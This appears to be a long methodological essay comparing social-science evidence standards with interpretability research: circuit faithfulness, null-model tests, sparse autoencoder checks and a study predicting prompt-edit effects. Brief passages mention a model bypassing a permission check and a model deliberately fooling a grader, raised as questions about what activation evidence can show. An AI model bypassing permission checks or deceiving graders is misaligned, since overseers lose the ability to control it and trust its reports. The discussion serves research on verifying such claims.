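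Todd and Wolpin attempted that harder task for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that from 1998 paid poor rural families in the trial if their children attended school regularly. The trial assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. The two economists built a model of how married couples decide when to have children and whether each child should study, work or stay at home. They fitted it only to families who had received no subsidy, meaning the control group and the treatment group before payments began. Then they predicted what the subsidy would do. (The published version is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).)

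Nobody in the data had ever been paid to attend school, so Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. A child who studies gives up a wage, so school costs the family more where wages are higher. If families respond to that cost, the model can predict how they would respond to a payment that offsets it.

For girls aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted an attendance rate of 74.9%, and the actual rate was 74.4%. For boys, it predicted 77.1%, and the actual rate was 76.3%. These predictions were close, but attendance was already fairly high without the subsidy, so the size of the change is a better test than the final level. For girls in the treatment villages, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and estimates from the trial ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the method. The model predicted about as large a rise for boys, but the trial found smaller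 effects, most of which could not be distinguished from zero.

The model predicted the boys' final attendance closely partly because two errors offset each other. It tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points, and it overestimated the subsidy's effect. A prediction of a network's accuracy after an ablation could be close for the same reason, so the predicted change in accuracy is worth checking as well as the predicted level.

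The model was also less accurate for smaller groups. Among children who had fallen behind but had finished sixth grade, it overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the trial's estimates for these groups were imprecise.

Todd and Wolpin did this because economists routinely revise a model until it fits the data used in estimation. They also found some tests on later data unconvincing. One earlier model of young men's careers had predicted their jobs at older ages, but careers follow strong age trends, so rival models that include those trends would do about equally well. They found a study of pensions more convincing. In 1982 a firm offered its older workers a bonus to retire, and economists used data from before the offer to predict how many would accept.

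The model had more or less passed its test, so researchers could use it to estimate the effects of untried policies, which a trial of one subsidy could not do. For example, it implied that paying only for sixth grade and above, with larger payments to keep the total cost the same, would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter. It also implied that paying families with no attendance condition would achieve only about a fifth of the original gain at a far higher cost.

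Researchers who hold data out have to assume more. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model without data from subsidised families, so they had to assume that a peso of subsidy affects a family exactly as a peso of a child's earnings does. Orazio Attanasio and colleagues included subsidised families when fitting their own model of PROGRESA, so they could let the two effects differ.

Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin later asked when holding data out is worth the lost information. If economists had a fixed list of models and judged them by the rules of probability, they should use all the data, since discarding any would only make their judgements worse. Holding data out makes sense when readers cannot tell how far modellers adjusted their models to the data. Hitchcock and Sober defended prediction under much the same condition. Interpretability research nearly always meets it, and also loses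 much less by holding data out, because a researcher who sets aside all the double ablations can run them the next day.

### Significant variables that predict little

Political scientists wanted prediction for a different reason. Their studies of civil war had identified many statistically significant causes but did little to help anticipate wars. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) examined two of the most influential models, one by James Fearon and David Laitin and the other by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. They compared each variable's statistical significance with how much it improved predictions, and concluded that significance could be a very misleading guide to which variables matter.

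An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Take 6,000 observations, each covering one country for one year. In the poorer half, war breaks out 3% of the time, and in the richer half 1% of the time. With this much data the difference is far beyond what chance would produce, at more than five standard errors. Yet even a poor country has a 97% chance of avoiding war in a given year, so the best single guess is always peace, and someone who makes that guess misses all 120 wars. (Poverty still helps a forecaster who gives probabilities, but not by much.)

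Ward and colleagues wanted conflict researchers to routinely check out-of-sample prediction, mainly on cases left out of the estimation. This is a weaker test than predicting the effect of an intervention, because a variable can forecast wars without causing them. Their complaint about relying on statistical significance also applies to neural networks. When a researcher runs a model on a million prompts, almost any attention head will have a statistically significant effect on the answer. Measuring how well the heads in a proposed circuit predict which answer the model will give is much more informative.

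Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues put these different aims into one scheme in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They classify a study by whether it focuses on particular effects or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it concerns the situation in which the data arose or one that has changed. The network examples in the table are not from the paper.

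| | Same situation | Changed situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular effects** | *Descriptive*: a probe finds tense in layer five | *Explanatory*: removing a head lowers the score |
| **Predicting outcomes** | *Predictive*: a classifier forecasts which new prompts the model will refuse | *Integrative*: a circuit forecasts the model's answers after an untried removal |

The out-of-sample intervention test belongs in the integrative cell, which Hofman and colleagues thought social scientists had neglected. Most circuit research belongs in the explanatory cell, because researchers show that an intervention has an effect, often a large one, but seldom predict the effect of the next one.

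### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small occasionally gives the wrong name in the indirect object task, and a circuit that explains its behaviour should give the wrong name on the same sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this on the original circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and on three found by automated search methods. They used the usual intervention, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages, but reported the results separately for sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. The model was wrong on 884 of 100,000 new sentences.

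| Circuit | Agrees with the model when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would match half of the model's mistakes. The circuit found by hand matched 15% and gave the right name on the other 85%. Based on these figures, the circuit is slightly more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%. Its faithfulness score was still 0.956 out of 1, because mistakes are too rare to affect an average much.

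Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean two things. Mueller and colleagues note in their benchmark that some want to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others want every part that affects its answers, including parts that make them worse. A circuit can achieve the first aim but not the second, and only the second is about explaining the model's behaviour.

Mistakes may tend to be close calls, where a small disturbance is enough to change the answer, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The gap remained in every setting for the indirect object circuits, the best known in the field, but shrank or disappeared in some other tasks. On a set of hard science questions, one circuit from the model Llama matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the mistakes, so it was bad at close calls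 in general. When the task was to complete the documentation of Python functions, one circuit matched mistakes slightly more often than correct answers.

The team then searched for missing parts by considering 3,574 ways of restoring a head's output at a particular position in the sentence, and chose 63 of them. On 26,000 held-out sentences, agreement on the model's 225 mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Random additions of a similar kind raised agreement on the mistakes to 41.3% at most. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name until agreement on correct answers fell by the same amount raised it to 20.4%.

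Many of the recovered mistakes depended on the object in the sentence, which has no role in the original three-step algorithm. When the team replaced what the added heads had picked up from a word like "bone" with what they would have picked up from "snack", the circuit went back to the right name on 107 of 137 sentences. In 68 of those, the change worked through the S-inhibition heads. If the full model works the same way, changing "bone" to "snack" in the sentence itself should often correct GPT-2 small's answer. The extended circuit was chosen to reproduce mistakes, so a correct prediction about edited sentences would be better evidence for it than a high score on more sentences of the same kind.

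### Scores that rank the worse circuit higher

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested whether it picks the right ones by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, based on how close its output probabilities were to the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, except in a task about comparing years, where they counted valid answers. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

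They ran four automated search methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Trusting the score in those cases lowered agreement by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. A single changed answer could move agreement by a third of a point on some tasks, so many of these pairs were close to ties. In a separate experiment, they made circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones, and 333 of the 2,879 misrankings lowered agreement by at least 5 points.

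Other interventions gave much worse results. When the team set outside activations to zero in the swapping experiment, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs on the task of comparing years, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Following the score in those cases lost an average of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues think this happens because the replaced activations change the inputs to the circuit's own parts. A circuit can then score well because it handles those unusual inputs, rather than because it works the way the model does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the model's normal activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that ranked the better circuit higher and also did so on new prompts.

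That is suggestive, but they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and a search that long might also overturn correct rankings. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how strong the evidence from the 96 is. The team also acknowledges that the measure of agreement is limited, because it comes from circuits running under replacement, and a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. So they show that the score predicts behaviour poorly, which makes it hard to trust as evidence about mechanism.

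Economists would recognise that a model that fits well under one set of conditions may do so because of those conditions. Ranking models by fit can then favour one that predicts poorly when an untried intervention changes the conditions.

### Predicting the effect of editing a prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether looking inside a model helps predict what it will do (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). They built CHIVE, a system in which one AI model looks for odd behaviour in another and investigates it by editing prompts.

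Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) returned values from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model treated 10 as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into questions with known answers. In each question, they described a behaviour and an edit and asked whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The answer was yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and they left out cases in between. The edits with little or no effect were plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth trying.

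A strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the questions along with the transcript. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words.

None of the tools changed the score by an amount distinguishable from zero on 1,294 questions about Gemma. The changes ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all the settings tried, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, and when another model tuned the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

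The predictor did use the tools' outputs. In the randomNum case, one tool's description of the activations pointed towards the misleading names. But other outputs missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

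The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a secret and asked an investigator to find it. A secret word stands out because it shows up in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the hard part is knowing which of many things it is.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed tools that read activations but not tools that change them, because patching would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. The result is therefore not evidence against ablation or patching. They don't know how well a perfect predictor could do, since some edits may have effects that nobody could foresee. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model that is deliberately fooling a grader may have clearer internal signs of it.

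A safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model might say, based on activations, that the model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. This reassures readers only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed the check had it regarded doing so as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a changed situation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone has tested them by intervening, though they admit that a clean test is often hard to design.

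### Whether prediction is enough

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Some interpretability researchers similarly hold that if a method helps people steer a model, catch its mistakes or forecast its behaviour, it hardly matters whether the explanation behind it is true. Neel Nanda and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view. They propose judging interpretability by practical tasks, partly to check whether researchers have understood anything.

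Testing for usefulness has much to recommend it, because usefulness is hard to fake when the task has a clear score and a fair baseline. CHIVE is such a test, and its baseline was a predictor that saw only the transcript. Without that baseline, the tools would have looked helpful, because the predictor that had them often cited them and was often right. Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder's output had suggested a cause for a model's strange behaviour. Two older models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the same cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

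The objection is that a black box can predict well without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. Both improved a great deal, even on types of prompt they had not seen in training. In a separate test, a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so there was no sign that the models were using information about themselves that other models lacked. They had learned regularities in behaviour. Training models to *explain* their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

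Whether this matters depends on what the prediction is for. A company that wants to know which prompts will make its chatbot rude can use a black-box predictor, test it regularly and replace it when it fails. If the company wants to know what the model would do once it could act without supervision, it can't collect examples first, so it would be relying on the predictor in conditions where nobody had tested it. Governments did the same with the forecasting models that Lucas criticised, although those models were extremely useful for forecasting the next quarter.

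A true explanation should predict better in new conditions because it identifies what stays the same when other things change. Todd and Wolpin could predict the effect of a subsidy from wages because their model assumed that families weigh both in the same way. But a successful prediction does not show that every part of an explanation is true. Their model also assumed that families cannot save and never have more than eight children, yet it predicted girls' attendance well. A circuit explanation might likewise predict the effect of a double ablation correctly and still misdescribe what one of the heads does, if the prediction did not depend on that description.

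A model based on theory does not always predict better than a purely statistical one. In the study of young men's careers that Todd and Wolpin describe, the model based on economic theory forecast white-collar employment better than the statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

Researchers could settle much of this dispute case by case. They could give a black box and a circuit the same results from single ablations, then compare how well each predicts the effects of double ablations and of a different kind of change, such as a new sentence structure. If the black box does as well on all of them, the results do not yet justify the extra claims made for the circuit.

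## Testing against rival explanations and against chance

A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predict the same result. Political scientists who study single events can't rerun a revolution to test rival explanations of it, so they use a method called process tracing. The researcher writes down the steps by which a cause may have led to an outcome in one case, then checks documents, interviews and the order of events for traces that those steps would have left.

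### Four tests for evidence from one case

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how likely we are to find it if the account is true and how likely if the account is false. David Collier explained the four resulting tests in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011).

Suppose a government drops a planned tax on mining. One account is that mining companies lobbied against it, and a rival account is that polls showed voters disliked it. The finance minister once worked for a mining company. This is a *straw in the wind*, evidence that fits the lobbying account slightly better but would be unsurprising under either. A *hoop test* is one that an account must pass to remain plausible. If lobbying caused the decision, the companies must have contacted ministers beforehand, so a complete record with no contact would all but refute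 the account. Finding contact would prove little, because mining companies contact ministers all the time.

A private memo in which the minister blames the companies' threat to close mines would be a *smoking gun*, because it would be very hard to explain under the rival account. But ministers seldom write such things down, so failing to find a memo hardly counts against lobbying. Complete and candid cabinet minutes might be *doubly decisive*, confirming one account and eliminating the other, but researchers rarely get them.

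Most evidence falls between these types. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, and Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, therefore put process tracing in terms of probability. If H is the account, R its rival and E the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much each test changes the confidence of a researcher who starts with even odds.

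| Test | Chance of the evidence if the account is true | Chance if the rival is true | Belief in the account with the evidence | Belief without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.60 | 62% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Evidence for a circuit is often very probable under the researcher's account and nearly as probable under its rivals. A high faithfulness score might have a probability of 0.95 if the circuit is the model's mechanism and 0.90 if the model uses a different but overlapping set of heads, because researchers tend to add parts to the circuit until the score is high. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the score raises belief in the account from 50% to about 51%. The smoking gun in the table has a ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12. It would take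 about 46 independent pieces of evidence like the faithfulness score to equal it, even though the faithfulness score is more probable under the account (0.95 against 0.60).

The kind of test an experiment provides also depends on the rest of the network. If no other head could take over from a name mover head, removing it would have to lower the score, and the ablation would be a hoop test. Because GPT-2 small has backup heads, the same ablation is closer to a straw in the wind. The swapped-role experiment on the S-inhibition heads is closer to a smoking gun. It reversed the model's preference between the names, which is hard to explain if those heads only track grammar.

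Fairfield and Charman want researchers to name specific rival explanations. "Lobbying was not the reason" covers dozens of accounts that lead us to expect different evidence, so nobody can say how probable a memo would be if that statement were true. They concede that nobody can estimate exactly how probable a piece of evidence is under a given explanation, but they think it is worth writing the probabilities down because two scholars who disagree can then see which piece of evidence they disagree about.

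People who study neural networks are better placed to test an explanation because they can often build a system in which it is false, look for the same evidence there, and count how often that evidence appears.

### Placebo tests and null models

Social scientists do something similar with placebo tests. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that American workers who used computers at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who did not, which looked like a reward for computer skills. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, found a similar premium in Germany and then ran the same analysis on other tools. Workers who used pens or pencils also earned considerably more, as did workers who sat while working. Pencil skills were presumably not the reason for the higher pay. Better-paid people tend to work at desks, and that could explain the computer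 premium too.

A placebo test requires something the researcher can safely assume has no effect, but in a society that assumption may be wrong. In a network, the researcher can ensure that the claimed mechanism is absent by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. A comparison case known to lack the mechanism is called a null model.

The best-known null model in brain research comes from a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

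*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose lead author is Maxime Méloux, collects similar results from AI. Heat maps that highlight the important parts of an image can still look sensible after someone randomises the network's weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. The paper therefore proposes applying the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculating

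p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough for the usual 5% threshold. If the real network beats all of them, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

This test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. In the first, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT did so well that the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the copies' results at any layer. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and they did better on the trained model than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

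The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small open model, represents where places are. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and only the later layers were random. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers gave slightly better results than random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

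A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. "Terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The activations of both BERT and its random copies therefore contain information about sentiment. These results undermine the inference that BERT learned to compute sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

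| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | One of thousands of uncorrected tests succeeds by luck, or the result changes with the random seed | Correct for the number of tests, repeat the analysis and report the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best available circuit reproduces the behaviour badly | Report how much the best explanation gets wrong |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment | Compare with null models |
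| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible circuits fit equally well | Allow fewer kinds of explanation, or try more kinds of intervention |

The salmon result was an estimation error, the easiest of these problems to fix. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and calls beating a random network "a low bar".

### Features found in random transformers

Some widely used scores fail even that test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder using a common automated method. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what the feature responds to. It then sees texts with some words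 marked and uses the description to judge which marked words activate the feature.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a check, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model meaningless input, replacing each occurrence of a word with a new list of random numbers. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the score does measure something.

It seems to measure mostly whether a feature is easy to describe. In an untrained version of the largest model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A language model can describe such features easily and correctly. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but not in those of the random models.

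The overlap had exceptions. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and earlier work by Anthropic had found that such scores did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders find something real in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the tool instead of the network. For each feature, a sparse autoencoder learns a direction in the space of activations and a rule for when the feature is active. They fixed either the directions or the rules at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for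 how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

However, these baselines still allow some learning, so they are not pure null models. Two of them leave half of the tool free to learn. The third lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something the autoencoder learned. That would reflect a lot of learning, because two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

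Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more damaging test, in which they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

### Circuits against random circuits

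Circuits have done better than feature scores in tests against chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set three strict tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. In the independence test, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's performance was unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, removing any connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant one. They simulated irrelevant connections by adding random ones and then removing them.

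The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. Of the other four, one continues a repeated pattern (induction), one completes the documentation of a Python function (docstring), one supplies a sentence's indirect object (indirect object identification), and one gives a year later than a stated year (greater-than).

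| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when Shi and colleagues find no significant departure from the ideal. Bad circuits would also pass if a test had little statistical power. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens, so failures are more informative than passes.

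Although the indirect object circuit failed all three tests, it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its selection is far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Comparison with random circuits doesn't help in choosing between the original circuit and the trimmed one, since both would be much more faithful than the random ones.

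### When several explanations fit equally well

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper reported 85 different circuits that reproduced this network's output perfectly. It then listed every way of reading the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

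They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons. (Later work has proved that, with flexible enough mappings, a researcher can find almost any algorithm in a network.)

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem.

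A wrong explanation may pass easily here because XOR has only four cases to get right. The study's own data give this some support, since the number of explanations fell when a network was trained on up to four logic gates at once. The study also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. That task is more realistic, but it still has only two possible answers. Nobody can count all the circuits in a language model, so we don't know how bad the problem is there.

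Some of these explanations may not be true rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. These two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both parts.

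Many of the 85 XOR circuits could likewise be overlapping parts of one redundant mechanism, in which case each circuit shows only one way of producing the answer. More interventions do not always distinguish between candidate explanations. The 159 mappings had already passed intervention tests, and in a large network nobody knows beforehand which further intervention would tell the candidates apart.

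Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem at the level of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. In an autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768. One of the 657 was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder generally made it more accurate, so it had been missing information.

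Larger autoencoders also merge features, so the largest one does not necessarily give the true list. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because training rewards having few active features, it favours the nine combinations even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

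Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second autoencoder on the features of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They concluded that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task. That advice is reasonable for practical work, but anyone who claims that a model has a feature for Einstein should say which autoencoder found it and whether others find it too.

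### How networks learn to combine permutations

These ambiguities have already led to a dispute. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a network receives two rearrangements and has to name the result of doing one after the other. Researchers train it on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and test it on the remaining 8,640. It can do well on those only by learning something about the rule.

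Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks learn these matrices and multiply them.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. One such set contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Roughly speaking, if the first rearrangement does that and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, together they move the first object to fifth place. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and more facts of this kind narrow the answer down to one. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered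 their networks, and that the earlier team had alleged a different algorithm.

A null model could not have settled this. A network with random weights cannot combine rearrangements at all, so both accounts beat it easily.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the weights and found a structure that both teams had missed. The weights do contain the matrices, which act on a small, fixed set of learned directions. With five objects, for example, there can be five evenly spaced directions in a four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects swaps these directions around. The rearrangements that take one direction to another form a coset. Both teams had apparently described part of the same mechanism.

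Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also scored the explanations in a way that does not depend on how convincing they look. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Trying every pair of inputs always gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should let the program skip much of that work. With a bad explanation, the guarantee is still true but low. With the new explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not get any useful guarantee.

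This is strong evidence for those 45%. For the rest, either the explanation is incomplete or the program doesn't make full use of it, and a low guarantee does not show which. The same doubt applies to the earlier explanations, because their rivals wrote the programs that tested them, and the original teams might have found better ones.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute to argue for a standard way of auditing claims, since both original papers had passed peer review. It proposes a public platform where researchers can keep posting criticisms and replications after publication. It also advises testing every method on null models, which is sensible but would not have helped in this dispute.

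### What a null model leaves open

Null models suit neural networks much better than placebo tests suit societies. A researcher can randomise a network's weights in moments and know that this removes whatever training put there, but nobody can make copies of a country with random institutions. Because the check is so quick, there is hardly any excuse for publishing a probe or a set of features without comparing it against a null model.

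A null model only gives the probability of the evidence if there is no mechanism. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that the proposed mechanism, a serious rival and chance are equally likely. The evidence has a probability of 0.95 under the proposed mechanism, 0.90 under the rival and 0.01 under chance. After seeing the evidence, the researcher should assign probabilities of 51% to the proposed mechanism, 48% to the rival and about half a percent to chance. The researcher can truthfully report a highly significant result even though the rival is almost as credible as the proposed mechanism.

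The compiled transformers that Shi and colleagues tested show that researchers can build a network with a chosen mechanism. To test whether a model uses one algorithm rather than another, a researcher could compile a network for each and run the planned experiment on both. If the results are the same, the experiment cannot distinguish between the algorithms, and the researcher learns this before running it on the real model. If the results differ, the researcher has measured the probabilities that Fairfield and Charman had to estimate by judgement.

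Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones and may have no backup heads, so these measurements would be only a rough guide to a language model. They also require somebody to have thought of the rival explanation. Nobody published the account of the permutation networks that now looks best until 2024, after two teams had already offered other explanations.

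## The system paradigm

The two teams that studied the permutation networks each wrote down an algorithm and argued that it matched the network's weights. The political scientist Eugene Meehan thought that explanation in the social sciences should have much the same form. In *Explanation in Social Science: A System Paradigm* (1968), he proposed that people explain an event by building a formal system, a set of variables and the rules that connect them, and showing that it matches a real situation. His idea helps in judging whether an algorithm matches a network. The Hungarian economist János Kornai later used the name "system paradigm" for a different idea, the study of whole societies and their institutions, which helps in judging what an account of separate parts leaves out.

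### Explanation by general laws

Meehan was arguing against the covering-law model, which the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. In this model, an explanation is an argument that deduces the event from at least one general law, usually along with some particular facts. Suppose a pipe burst last night. Any sealed, full pipe of this kind bursts when the water in it freezes. This pipe was sealed and full, and its water froze, so it had to burst. Hempel also allowed a weaker version in which the premises make the event highly probable.

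The laws do not have to be about causes, which leads to a well-known difficulty. Anyone can deduce a tower's height from the angle of the sun and the length of the tower's shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the tower is that tall.

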